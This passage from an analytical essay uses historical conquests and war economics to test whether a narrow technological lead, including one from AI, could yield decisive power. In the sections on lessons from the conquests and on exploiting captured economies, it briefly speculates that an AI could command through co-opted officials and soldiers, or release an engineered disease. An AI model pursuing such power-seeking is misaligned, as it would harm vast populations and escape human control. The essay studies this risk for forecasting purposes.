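The timing partly supports him. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, held Moctezuma hostage and been driven out of the city. The disease killed Moctezuma's successor, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies, and the surviving Aztecs held out through a three-month siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war that Atahualpa had just won, though Hoffman cites doubts that it was smallpox. The 90 percent figure describes a collapse over several generations, to which forced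 labour, hunger and war also contributed. Far fewer people had died by the time the capitals fell.

Still, Kokotajlo had weak grounds for dropping the caveat altogether. After his reading, he put Cortés's chance of winning without disease at more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50. If the true figure was near 10 percent, Cortés would probably have lost without disease. The narrative Kokotajlo relied on also dates from the nineteenth century and draws heavily on the conquerors' accounts.

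Restall names three main causes: disease, divisions among the indigenous peoples, and steel weapons. He thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of them had been missing. If he is right, it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the victory.

Disease probably helped the Spanish more in keeping power than in winning it. In the 1570s, Spanish America had perhaps 8 to 10 million Native Americans and only about 150,000 people of Spanish ancestry. The Spanish ruled by taking over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Repeated epidemics made a large revolt harder during the decades when Spanish rule was still weak.

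### A military lead in slow-growing economies

Disease can't explain why the invaders of the Americas were European, since Chinese or Ottoman invaders would have had the same immunity. Hoffman attributes this to the centuries Europe's rulers had spent improving gunpowder weapons, armed ships, fortresses and the organisation needed to use them. He explains why they did so by modelling war as a *tournament*, a contest in which rivals make huge efforts to win a prize.

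In a simple version, two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost, b, to set up an army and a tax system, and then decides how much more to spend. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total spending. Raising each unit of resources costs the first ruler c₁ in money and political trouble, and costs the second c₂. If both fight, together they spend

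P / (c₁ + c₂)

and the second ruler finds it worth fighting only if

P × (c₁ / (c₁ + c₂))² > b

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and both costs are 1. The rulers spend 50 between them, and each expects to gain 25 before paying the fixed cost. If the second ruler's cost rises to 9, total spending falls to 10 and his expected gain falls to 1. He will then not fight if the fixed cost is above 1, and the stronger ruler has little reason to improve his weapons.

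Armies improved their weapons largely by using them, so a region without evenly matched rivals learned slowly. The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, lists Hoffman's four conditions for rapid progress: frequent war, heavy spending, the use of gunpowder in particular, and rulers who can easily copy one another's advances. Western Europe met all four, and its major powers were at war 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600. China's emperors often had no rival of similar strength and spent much of their effort fighting nomadic cavalry, against which early guns were of little use. Indian states fought constantly, but Hoffman argues that their rulers found it harder to raise money.

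His evidence that this produced unusual progress comes from prices. If guns become cheaper compared with the wages, metal and wood that go into them, gunmakers must be getting more productive. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, applied this test to scattered records from England, France and Germany.

| Product | Years | Productivity growth per year |
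|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6% |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1% |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4% |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6% |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8% |
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0% |

Productivity in large sectors of pre-industrial economies rarely grew by more than 0.1 percent a year over long periods. Over the 322 years of the French artillery series, growth at that rate would raise productivity by 38 percent, while growth at 0.6 percent would raise it almost sevenfold. The armies that used the guns also improved. Hoffman estimates that a French infantryman could fire ten times as many successful shots per minute in 1750 as in 1600.

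Some of the estimates are uncertain. Hoffman had very few prices for English muskets, and the result for French muskets is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Part of the fall in French artillery prices came from a switch from bronze to cheaper iron. But he left out ships, where Europe's progress was probably greatest, and did not adjust for improvements in guns, so the true rates may well be higher. Comparisons with Asia are harder. Relative to food prices, muskets cost three to nine times as much in early seventeenth-century China as in England or France, but this estimate rests on two Chinese prices.

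Overall growth would not have revealed this narrow lead. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that western European income per head grew by less than 0.2 percent a year between 1500 and 1820, while the means of violence improved several times as fast. But the lead was expensive. In the 1780s, war took more than 7 percent of GDP in France and 12 percent in Britain, so the broad economy paid for the weapons even though it was barely growing.

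The price evidence also explains Mexico and Peru less well than the later conquests. Most of the recorded gains came after 1532, and Pizarro's greatest advantage was horsemen with swords and lances. From his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first and guns below steel armour and steel weapons. Cavalry and steel had been familiar in Europe and Asia since ancient times, and they gave a lead in the Americas because of thousands of years of separation. Hoffman himself wrote in 2011 that the European advantage in the Americas was biological rather than military, but he argued in his 2015 book that disease alone could not explain the conquests.

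### Where Europeans lost

J. C. Sharman, a political scientist at Cambridge, argues that Europeans had no general military advantage in Asia and Africa before the late eighteenth century. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), he points out that they usually sent small expeditions, many of them private, rather than the large, drilled armies that fought in Europe. These expeditions survived by finding allies and deferring to powerful local rulers. The rulers could often tolerate the Europeans, who mostly wanted to control trade at sea, because the rulers' own wealth came from land.

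European forces also suffered many defeats. Chinese fleets defeated the Portuguese off the Chinese coast in 1521 and 1522. A Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese invasion force in 1578 and killed the king who led it. Persia took Hormuz from the Portuguese in 1622 with the help of English ships. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong drove the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662, and Omani forces captured the Portuguese fort at Mombasa in 1698. Hoffman also lists Portugal's failure to conquer the kingdom of Ndongo, in what is now Angola.

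Hoffman's strongest counterexample is Malacca, a port in modern Malaysia. In 1511 Albuquerque captured it from nearly 20 times as many defenders, whose war elephants his men turned back with pikes. In 1568 its Portuguese garrison and their allies survived a siege by a force ten times as large. These victories show that Europeans could take and hold a fort that ships could supply, but not that they could have defeated a large Asian state inland.

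Hoffman also notes that Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land by 1800. But Europe itself accounts for 8 percentage points of this, and much of the rest was in the Americas and Siberia. Land share is a poor measure of power over people when so many people lived in China and India. Sharman is therefore more convincing about Asia before 1750, while Hoffman better explains why Europeans later pulled so far ahead. Britain's conquests in India and its war with China came in that later period.

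### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose unusual successes, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and that the conquerors did not have many failed attempts. But Pizarro's first two voyages towards Peru, in the 1520s, both turned back. Maya warriors badly beat a Spanish expedition to Yucatán in 1517, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them survived to reach Mexico. Hernando de Soto conquered nothing in North America between 1539 and 1543 and lost about half of his roughly 600 men.

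In a later discussion, Kokotajlo guessed that there were one or two comparable failures for every success. Expeditions would then have succeeded between a third and a half of the time, which is remarkably often for such small forces and suggests that they had a real advantage. But Spain also lost little when an expedition disappeared, so its adventurers could keep trying until one of them found a vulnerable empire. A government that attacked a nuclear-armed rival could not count on a second attempt.

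Success depended on the type of opponent as well as on the size of the lead. Centralised empires fell quickly because the Spanish could capture the ruler and take over his government, whereas Hoffman notes that less hierarchical peoples were much harder to conquer. The Plains Indians adopted European horses and guns and fought on into the nineteenth century.

### What carries over to other narrow leads

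The most transferable part of Kokotajlo's argument is how a small group can use other people's strength. An AI system or a company could rely on allies' soldiers and give orders through officials whom people already obey, as Pizarro did through Atahualpa. The conquerors seized their economic base, so starting without factories or tax revenue doesn't rule out lasting power. A modern state also has central institutions that someone could take over from within.

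Surprise would be much harder to repeat. The Incas had never seen a horse and had heard nothing about Mexico, whereas governments today watch one another closely and can copy or steal new technology. The Aztecs and Incas couldn't strike back at Spain, but a modern attacker would risk retaliation at home. Immunity to smallpox has no obvious modern equivalent, unless an engineered disease were released by the only people immune to it, or by an AI, which has no body to infect. None of the three conquerors came close to world domination, since Cortés and Pizarro each defeated one isolated empire and Albuquerque held only ports.

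The conquests support the narrow-lead position more than the atomic bomb does, because small forces gained lasting control over millions of people without an economic boom. This is evidence against the claim that a lead must first become economic growth. It is weaker evidence against the view that lasting power needs a broad economy, since the conquerors relied on huge local armies, ships and weapons from Europe, and the economies they captured. A full list of European expeditions, with their size, allies, opponents and exposure to disease, would give a better estimate of how often a small lead was enough. For AI, the closest test would be whether a system could win and keep the obedience of officials or soldiers who knew what it was trying to do.

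## Britain's conquests in India and its war with China

Historians have estimated GDP for Britain, India and China, so Britain's conquest of India and defeat of China are easier to compare with economic growth than the Spanish conquests are. In 1750 India's economy was eight or nine times as large as Britain's, yet by 1818 a British trading company was the strongest power in India. In 1842 Britain forced China to accept a treaty on British terms, though China's economy was about five times as large as Britain's.

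### Output in Britain, India and China

The table gives total output in billions, with output per head in brackets. Both are in 1990 international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries. The older estimates are Maddison's, which count Ireland as part of Britain. The newer figures per head are rounded from the series that Broadberry (2020) charts in *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, a survey of recent research. The newer totals are those figures multiplied by approximate populations.

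| Year | Estimates | Britain | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | Maddison | 11 (1,250) | 91 (550) | 83 (600) |
| 1700 | Newer | 10 (1,560) | 100 (620) | 150 (1,100) |
| 1750 | Newer | 13 (1,710) | 110 (570) | 165 (730) |
| 1820 | Maddison | 36 (1,710) | 111 (530) | 229 (600) |
| 1840 | Newer | 50 (2,600) | 120 (580) | 250 (600) |

These numbers are rough, especially for Asia. Maddison openly relied on conjecture for the years before 1870, and the newer estimate of Chinese output per head in 1700 is nearly twice his. For India, historians have only one estimate every 50 years between 1600 and 1800. Even if Indian output in 1750 was a quarter lower than the table shows, it would still have been about six times Britain's.

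Britain was far ahead in output per head, and the gap was growing. *India and the great divergence* (Broadberry, Custodis and Gupta, 2015) estimates that Indian output per head was over 60 percent of the British level in 1600 but less than 15 percent by 1871. India was falling behind before the conquest began. China's output per head also fell in the eighteenth century. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) finds a declining trend even in the Yangzi delta, one of China's richest regions.

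Britain's conquests would have been hard to predict from its economic growth. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that the economy grew about 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780 and 1.4 percent from 1780 to 1801. Earlier researchers had estimated about 2.1 percent for the second period. Much of the growth came from a rising population. By Broadberry's figures, output per head rose only 0.44 percent a year between the 1750s and the 1800s, less than a quarter of the long-run American rate. Britain conquered Bengal before its growth sped up, so an observer who waited for faster growth before worrying about British power would have missed the conquest.

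### How the East India Company took Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading company with fortified ports at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. In the seventeenth century, most of India belonged to the Mughal Empire, which was too strong for the Company to defeat on land. The empire began to break up after the emperor Aurangzeb died in 1707. Provincial governors became independent rulers, and military commanders set up their own states. Bengal, in the north-east, was one of the richest provinces. Its ruler, the nawab, still acknowledged the emperor but no longer obeyed him.

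In 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daula, captured Calcutta after a dispute over the Company's fortifications. Robert Clive retook it with soldiers from Madras and Royal Navy ships. He then plotted to replace the nawab with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, supported the plot.

At Plassey in June 1757, the Company had about 3,000 men, 900 of them Europeans, and the nawab had about 50,000. Most of the nawab's army stood aside because Mir Jafar commanded much of it. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) quotes an Indian historian who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Mir Jafar became nawab and paid the Company and its officers enormous sums.

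Buxar, in October 1764, was a real battle. By then the Company had replaced Mir Jafar with another nawab, Mir Qasim, who rebuilt Bengal's army and turned against the Company. He allied with the Mughal emperor and the ruler of neighbouring Awadh. Their combined army of perhaps 40,000 lost to about 7,000 Company soldiers, most of them Indian.

In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect Bengal's taxes. *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788* (Bérubé, 2020) stresses that the grant also burdened the Company with the duties of a territorial government. Eight years after Plassey, a company with a few thousand soldiers had gained the revenue of a province with perhaps 20 to 30 million people, about three times as many as Britain.

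It is uncertain how far better weapons explain this. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy is sceptical. The Europeans brought useful knowledge of drilled infantry, flintlock muskets and mobile artillery, but Indian rulers hired European officers and copied their methods. Roy notes in *Origins of Colonialism* (2025) that the Company's first standing armies included runaway sailors and prisoners, and that it later lost several times to Mysore and the Marathas, two of its main Indian rivals. Still, treachery can't explain Buxar, where the Company beat an army several times larger. Drill and discipline probably gave the Company an advantage in the 1760s, which shrank as its rivals learned from their defeats.

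France's East India Company had much the same weapons and methods as Britain's and also allied with Indian rulers, but it lost to the British, who had more money and a stronger navy. Military skill was therefore not enough by itself. The British company also had far more resources than the 3,000 men at Plassey suggest. In the 1750s it sold roughly £2 million of goods a year in London, about as much as the nawab collected in taxes.

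### How Bengal paid for the later wars

The Company's strongest remaining rivals were Mysore, in the south, and the Marathas, a loose confederation of states in western and central India under a chief minister called the Peshwa. The table gives Roy's estimates of their annual revenue in millions of pounds.

| State | Early estimate | Middle estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company | 3 (1764) | 8 (1800) | 13 (1818) |
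| The Peshwa | 4 (1764) | 4 (1800) | 1.6 (1818) |
| Mysore | 0.8 (1770) | 2.8 (1792) | 0.4 (1799, reduced territory) |

Bengal's own tax revenue rose from about £2 million a year under the last nawabs to over £5 million about 25 years after the Company took control. Roy attributes the whole increase to the Company taking more from landlords. The increase did not come from higher productivity in Bengal, where a famine in 1770 killed perhaps several million people and temporarily cut the Company's revenue.

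Landlords collected taxes from the peasants and passed part of the money on. The nawabs had sent armed men to make landlords pay, but rarely took a defaulter's land. The Company turned landlords' rights into property that they could sell and defend in court, and it auctioned the estates of those who failed to pay. This weakened the large landlords who had kept private armies and replaced some of them with bankers and officials.

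This kind of change doesn't show up in GDP because the harvest is no larger. The Company's total revenue more than quadrupled between 1764 and 1818, mainly because it ruled more land and taxed it more heavily.

The Company spent most of the money on war. In 1796 and 1797, direct military costs took 81 percent of its revenue. Bengal's taxes didn't cover the full cost of the wars, but they gave lenders a reason to expect repayment. The Company's interest-bearing debt rose from 120 percent of annual revenue in 1793 to over 300 percent in 1809. It raised about 90 percent of its war finance in India, where interest rates were roughly twice those in England. By 1808 it had a standing army of 153,000, most of them Indians.

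This income also allowed the Company to survive defeats. In 1779 a Maratha army surrounded a Company force and made it surrender, and the next year Mysore destroyed another. The Company still went on to take half of Mysore's territory in 1792 and conquer the state in 1799. It defeated the Marathas in two further wars, which ended in 1805 and 1818.

The Company's rivals found it much harder to keep fighting. Indian rulers often paid commanders with the right to collect taxes from a district, so a long war left the central government with less income. Rulers came to depend more on irregular soldiers who supplied their own horses and lived partly by plunder. Geography also favoured the Company, which in the 1790s collected about £52 per square mile in Bengal, compared with £14 in what remained of Mysore after its defeat. Roy adds that ports gave the Company more reliable food supplies and attracted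 merchants and skilled workers from inland.

Roy's explanation fits the later wars better than the first, because the Company did not have Bengal's taxes until it had defeated Bengal. Bengal's wealth had also failed to protect the nawabs. Roy acknowledges this difficulty and answers that rich land helped a government only if it could control the people who collected its taxes.

The revenue figures are also uncertain because few Indian states left usable accounts. Two estimates from the time put the Maratha states' combined income at £12 million in 1792 and £16 million in 1800. Roy considers these exaggerated. If they were right, the Marathas had a higher income than the Company in 1800, and divided leadership would explain their defeat better than a lack of money.

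### Why India's total GDP overstates its strength

No government commanded the output of all India. The Company fought one state or coalition at a time, usually with Indian allies, so it never faced anything close to India's full resources. In the 1790s Hyderabad and the Marathas helped it defeat Mysore, although the Marathas were its next target. Many rulers who ceded territory did so under military pressure, so "conquest" is probably still a fair word, but Roy describes a group of historians who reject it because the Company gained so much through alliances.

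Each state could also use only the part of output it collected. By Roy's estimates, all the states in India, including the Company's territories, raised between £22 million and £29 million around 1800, or two to three shillings per person. The British government raised roughly £30 million in the same period, or about £3 per person, from a much smaller economy. Goods were cheaper in India, so the gap in purchasing power was smaller, but prices alone can't account for a more than twentyfold difference in revenue per person.

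Gupta, Ma and Roy (2016) find that India and China raised less revenue per person than European states. India's rulers were often too weak to take more. According to a review of his work in the magazine Open, Roy writes that the Mughals and their successors "were as poor as the peasants they taxed".

Most of Britain's £30 million in taxes paid for wars with France, so the fairer comparison is between the Company's £8 million and the revenue of each state it fought. In the 1760s the Peshwa probably had more revenue than the Company, but by 1800 the Company had twice as much as the Peshwa. Political scientists make a similar correction when they subtract the costs of feeding and governing a large population from its total output. Michael Beckley has tested this method on a long record of wars.

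### The First Opium War

Unlike India, China was united under a single government, the Qing dynasty. British merchants bought Chinese tea partly with money from selling opium, much of which the East India Company produced in Bengal. The opium trade was illegal in China, and in 1839 the Chinese official Lin Zexu forced foreign merchants in Canton to hand over more than 20,000 chests of opium, which he then destroyed. Britain sent a fleet to demand compensation and better terms of trade.

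The first expedition, in 1840, had 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 soldiers. By the final campaign in 1842, the British had roughly 10,000 soldiers in China, many of them from India. The conquest of Bengal had provided part of the army as well as the opium. The Qing had perhaps 800,000 soldiers on paper, but they were scattered across the empire, where they did much of the policing. The British could move by sea and attack a port before reinforcements arrived by land.

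Steamships gave the British a narrower but very useful advantage. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer owned by the Company, needed only about six feet of water, so it could go up rivers too shallow for large warships. It could also tow sailing ships against the wind and current. Many Chinese forts had heavy guns in fixed positions, so British ships bombarded them while soldiers landed and attacked from the side. Chinese infantry mostly carried bows, spears and matchlock guns, which were slower and less reliable than British muskets.

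In July 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal met the Yangzi River. The canal carried grain from the south to Beijing, so the British could now interrupt the capital's food supply. They then moved their fleet to Nanjing and threatened to attack it. Chinese negotiators signed a treaty there in August.

The treaty required China to open five ports to British trade, give up Hong Kong and pay 21 million silver dollars. The payment was worth about £4.5 million, less than a tenth of the British government's annual revenue. The emperor kept his throne, his army and almost all his territory. The treaty didn't even legalise opium, and China did so only during a second war with Britain in the 1850s.

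China had the larger economy, but economic size is again a poor guide to what each government could spend. Historians usually put the Qing government's recorded annual revenue at 40 to 45 million taels of silver, or about £13 million to £15 million. Local officials also collected money that never reached the central accounts. Britain's government took in about £50 million a year and spent only a small part of it on the war.

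Britain's economy had also changed since Plassey. Its output grew by about 2.1 percent a year between the 1800s and the 1850s, and industrial output grew by 3 percent a year from 1801 to 1851, by Broadberry's figures. That was fast for the time, though output per head rose by only 0.74 percent a year. The *Nemesis* came from a shipyard near Liverpool, in a country with plenty of cheap coal, iron and engineers. Britain's lead was narrow in the sense that a few steamers made a large difference, but a broad industrial economy produced those steamers.

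### Coercion and rule

Britain could coerce China by threatening a few valuable places until the Chinese government preferred to pay. Ruling China would have required control of the countryside, an administration to collect taxes and enough soldiers to put down revolts. The Company had used 153,000 soldiers to hold its position in India, which had about 200 million people. The same ratio of soldiers to people would have required about 300,000 soldiers in China, more than twice the size of the whole British army in 1840. That estimate is probably too low, because the Company didn't yet rule all of India directly.

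Britain could in principle have recruited Chinese soldiers and officials, as the Company had recruited Indians. But China in 1840 had no independent states looking for an ally, and no emperor who lacked an army and would sell the right to collect taxes. Britain also had little reason to try, since opening the ports gave its merchants most of what they wanted with far less effort than conquest.

Winning a treaty like the one signed in Nanjing falls well short of decisive strategic advantage. An actor with superior AI-designed weapons might similarly win trade terms or territory from a larger rival without being able to disarm it. Such coercion could still lead to larger gains. Britain returned to war with China in 1856, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, but the Qing dynasty survived for another half-century.

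### Winning someone else's economic base

In India, Britain expanded its economic base as it conquered, rather than controlling a larger economy from a small one. The East India Company seized Bengal with a modest force, Indian allies and British naval support, then used Bengal's taxes and credit to defeat states that might otherwise have outlasted it. This resembled the feedback in Sytsma's model, where an early lead produces a larger one, but the Company gained by transferring wealth rather than increasing it. Rivals could copy its military advantages within a few decades, but they couldn't match the financial lead it built from Bengal's revenue and credit.

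A conqueror today might find a modern economy harder to exploit than a farming one, because taking part of an unwilling farmer's harvest is easier than running a chip factory that needs specialised engineers and supplies from many countries. But the political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers have extracted a great deal from modern societies. Germany, for example, took more than a third of French output in some years of the Second World War. An AI that could supervise workers and detect resistance cheaply might make such exploitation easier. A nuclear-armed state, however, could retaliate before the attacker seized its factories.

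The Indian case moderately supports the view that a narrow lead can be enough to begin a bid for power, because a small force gained a large province while British growth was slow. It is strong evidence against the claim that a lead must first produce unusual economic growth. It also supports the view that lasting power requires a broad economy, provided that a leader can acquire that economy by force. The war with China is further evidence that a narrow military lead can coerce a much larger economy, but not that it can rule one. Historians could sharpen the Indian evidence by separating the money that came from London from the money taken in Bengal in the Company's accounts for 1757 to 1765. For AI, the most useful evidence would be an estimate of how much of a captured economy's output an occupier could keep if its engineers refused to cooperate and its foreign suppliers stopped deliveries.

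## Whether the richer side wins wars

In 1842, Britain forced a treaty on China, whose economy was about five times as large. In both world wars, however, the richer side won. Kennedy used those wars to support his theory of great powers, but Eloranta and Hoffman complain in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that his book contains little credible numerical information. They credit later researchers with better data, which suggest that resources were an important reason for the Allied victories. Harrison (2012) uses such data in *Why the Wealthy Won* to argue that the Allies won mainly because they were richer.

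### Output and weapons in the world wars

The first table shows Allied GDP divided by enemy GDP. Harrison holds each territory's output at its 1913 or 1938 level, so the ratios change only when countries join a war, leave it or conquer one another.

| Date | All territories, including colonies | Main powers only |
|---|---|---|
| November 1914 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| November 1918 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1938 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
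| 1942 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

The second table does the same for soldiers and the weapons each side produced. For the Second World War, Harrison counts soldiers by the years they served and counts self-propelled guns as tanks.

| Allied total divided by enemy total | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Rifles | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Artillery | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Machine guns | 2.1 | 2.9 |
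| Aircraft | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Tanks | 89 | 4.3 |

In 1938 Germany, Italy and Japan produced almost 50% more than Britain and France. They did very well until 1941, when Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. The main Allied powers then had twice the output of their enemies. A leading country therefore has to outmatch both its present rivals and the countries it would drag into the war or frighten into joining.

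Colonies helped much less than their size suggests. In 1913 Britain's colonies, excluding self-governing ones such as Canada, had eight times Britain's population and about the same total output. But most of that output fed people who lived far from the war and were hard for colonial governments to tax. Britain got its wartime food mainly from the United States and Canada rather than India.

### Why rich economies could fight for longer

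A country can fight only with what it can spare from keeping its people alive. In a poor country most adults work on farms that produce little more than their own families eat. If the army takes many of them, the rest can't feed everyone.

Harrison argues that food shortages destroyed the poorer powers in the First World War. Governments took young men and horses from the farms, and factories that had made cloth and tools for villagers switched to weapons. Peasants then had little reason to sell grain, because there was nothing to buy with the money. Governments made matters worse by offering low fixed prices. The army had first claim on the food that did reach the market, so city workers went hungry even when the country as a whole had enough. In Russia the shortages helped bring about the revolution of 1917. British and American farmers, by contrast, got higher prices and grew more.

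Harrison counts Germany among the countries that lost because they were poor. It had excellent heavy industry, but many of its workers were still on unproductive farms.

He supports this with statistics from both wars. A country with twice the income per head of another typically moved about 19 percentage points more of its GDP into government or military spending in its first full year of fighting. That estimate adjusts for distance from the front and for the unusual Soviet economy, but it is based on only 14 cases.

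There is weaker evidence that richer countries also increased their total output more. Income per head seems to explain much of the difference, but the richest countries, such as the United States and Australia, were also the furthest from the fighting. American factories may have done so well partly because they were not bombed. When Harrison controls for distance, he can no longer distinguish the effect of income from zero.

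Wealth also made mistakes less damaging. In 1917, Germany had new munitions factories standing idle for lack of coal and workers, and American officers warned of much the same problem in 1942. The waste helped ruin the German economy, but the United States was rich enough to withstand it.

### Short wars and the Soviet exception

These advantages mattered only after a war had lasted long enough for the richer side to use them. The aggressors in both world wars planned for quick victories. Harrison thinks this almost worked for Germany in 1914, and it did work for Germany and Japan in their campaigns between 1937 and early 1941. Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940, although Britain and France together had a larger economy than Germany's. Economic strength began to affect the outcome only after the Allies had stopped the German army at the Marne in September 1914 and outside Moscow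 in December 1941.

This qualification matters because supporters of the narrow-lead position also imagine a contest that ends before the loser can mobilise. But Germany's victory over France is a poor example of a technological lead. Many French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than German tanks. Germany won because it concentrated its tanks, coordinated them with aircraft by radio and attacked where the French didn't expect it.

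The Soviet Union is Harrison's other exception. He thinks that, given its size and income, it should have collapsed in 1942. Instead it moved about 32 percentage points more of its GDP into the war in the first year than a market economy with the same income would have. It equipped its ground and air forces as generously as countries two or three times as rich. Stalin had forced the peasants onto collective farms before the war, so the state could take grain for soldiers and factory workers first and leave the peasants the rest.

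In *War and Power*, the historian Phillips O'Brien (2025) argues that people greatly overrate the Soviet contribution to Germany's defeat and points out that the Soviet Union needed enormous amounts of aid. Even on Harrison's more generous view, a government's control of its economy made up for only a twofold or threefold gap in income. A small state facing an economy 20 times as large would need a much greater advantage.

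Harrison also warns against applying his findings outside the years from 1914 to 1945. Earlier governments could not devote half of national income to war, because most people were too poor to pay such high taxes. Since 1945, nuclear weapons have let small rich countries and large poor ones buy devastating force for a few billion dollars. His evidence for the importance of wealth therefore does not extend to weapons powerful enough to offset an economic disadvantage.

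### How much quality can make up for numbers

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the losses that two fighting forces inflict on each other. Vandenbroucke (2023), in *On the Economic Mechanics of Warfare*, uses them to model a whole war. Suppose one side has A weapons, each of which destroys a enemy weapons a year, and the other has B weapons, each of which destroys b. Then:

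- Yearly losses of the first side = b × B
- Yearly losses of the second side = a × A

If neither side gets reinforcements, the quantity aA² − bB² stays the same throughout the fighting. The first side therefore wins if

a × A² > b × B²

Under Lanchester's square law, doubling the quality of a force doubles its strength, but doubling its size quadruples its strength. Size matters more because extra weapons do more damage and also give the enemy more to destroy, without making the enemy's fire any more effective.

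A force of 500 facing 1,000 thus needs weapons four times as good to fight to a draw. If the weapons were equally good, the larger force would destroy all 500 and have about 866 left. A force a tenth the size of its enemy would need weapons 100 times as good.

The law also implies that cheaper weapons can be more useful than better ones. In the earlier example, the rival's economy was three times as large as the leader's, but AI designs made each dollar the leader spent on weapons worth five of the rival's. If the designs made ordinary weapons five times cheaper, the leader would have five weapons for every three of the rival's, and a strength of 25 against 9. If they instead made each weapon five times better at the same price, the leader would have one weapon for every three of the rival's, and a strength of 5 against 9.

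Vandenbroucke adds reinforcements, which makes it possible to see when a head start beats a larger economy. If both sides' weapons are equally good and each destroys k enemy weapons a year, his condition for the first side to win reduces to

k × (A₀ − B₀) > y − x

A₀ and B₀ are the numbers of weapons the two sides have at the start, and x and y are the numbers they make each year. Suppose the leader starts with 600 weapons against 200 but makes only 100 a year, while its rival makes 300. Under these equations, the leader wins if each weapon destroys more than half an enemy weapon a year. If each destroys one a year, the leader wins in about eight months. If each destroys only a quarter of a weapon a year, the war lasts long enough for the rival's higher production to matter, and the rival wins in about seven years. The initial stock of weapons matters more when the two sides destroy each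 other's forces faster, which is a simple form of Harrison's contrast between short and long wars.

All of this assumes what Vandenbroucke calls *aimed fire*, where each weapon can find a target however few remain. If soldiers fire into an area without seeing their targets, a larger force also offers more targets. Strength is then quality multiplied by numbers, so a force half the size needs only twice the quality to match the larger one. Real battles mix both kinds of fire, and also depend on terrain, surprise and whether one side runs away. Vandenbroucke also leaves out attacks on factories, an obvious target for a leader in AI with a smaller economy. He reports that his version reproduces the pattern of shipping losses in the Pacific War well, but that doesn't mean it would predict the losses in another war.

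Lanchester's square law is a strong argument against relying on weapons that are only somewhat better than the enemy's, but not against relying on weapons that leave the enemy unable to fight back. This is the law's most important limit for a narrow lead. If b, the effectiveness of each enemy weapon, falls to zero, the number of enemy weapons makes no difference. A cyberattack that disabled an air force for a week would make the number of its aircraft irrelevant during that week.

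### German rockets and American bombs

In the Second World War, Germany had several weapons more advanced than anything the Allies used. The V-2 was the first long-range ballistic missile, and no defence could stop it once in flight. Harrison estimates that Germany made up to 6,000 ballistic missiles, while the Allies made none. The United States made four atomic bombs. It tested one, dropped two on Japan and kept one.

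The V-2 was a remarkable machine, but it gave Germany an expensive way to do what the Allies were already doing on a much larger scale. Each missile carried about a tonne of explosive and often missed its target by several kilometres. All 6,000 together could have carried less than half the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1944 Allied bombers could drop 6,000 tonnes in a few days, then return to base to reload.

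The Hiroshima bomb had roughly 15,000 times the explosive power of a V-2. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the blast's energy, so one atomic bomb could flatten perhaps 600 times as much ground as one rocket. In March 1945 the United States needed about 280 aircraft to burn down a large part of Tokyo, but five months later a single aircraft could destroy a smaller city.

Other German weapons came too late or depended on things Germany didn't have. It built about 1,400 Me 262 jet fighters, which were much faster than Allied fighters, but it lacked fuel, trained pilots and the metals for durable engines. It also completed 118 Type XXI submarines, which could travel underwater for much longer than earlier models. Only two left on combat patrols before the surrender, and neither sank a ship.

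The difference between the V-2 and the atomic bomb suggests that a new weapon, including one designed by AI, can overcome a large economic disadvantage if each unit does something the enemy could not match by spending a few times more on older weapons. The atomic bomb met that condition, unlike the V-2, but only the richest country in the world managed to build an atomic bomb during the war.

### Tests on hundreds of battles and disputes

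The world wars are only two cases, and the same few countries fought in both. Beckley (2010), in *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, looked at several hundred battles between 1904 and 1982. For each battle, he divided the attacker's casualties by the defender's and compared the result with the two countries' incomes per head. Richer countries usually suffered fewer casualties for each one they inflicted. The pattern was similar in a separate set of two-country wars from 1898 to 1987.

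In Beckley's main statistical model, which covers 223 battles, an attacker twice as rich per head as the defender had a casualty ratio about 27 percent lower than if the two had been equally rich, assuming he used natural logarithms. That is a useful advantage, but much smaller than the fourfold difference in quality that a force half the size of its enemy needs under the square law.

Beckley also tested whether states could get good armies just by spending more. Once he allowed for income per head and other factors, spending more on each soldier had no clear effect. He thinks this is because modern weapons need technicians, spare parts, good officers and reliable communications, which rich economies produce for civilian purposes anyway. If he is right, a poor country that bought or stole AI-designed weapons might struggle to use them.

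The number of battles makes his results look more solid than they are. Many of the battles come from the world wars and the Arab–Israeli wars, so they are not independent tests. When he measured development by steel production or energy use instead of income, the effect of development became statistically insignificant in models that included the combatants' religious cultures. He also measured success by which side suffered fewer casualties, and that side can still lose the war.

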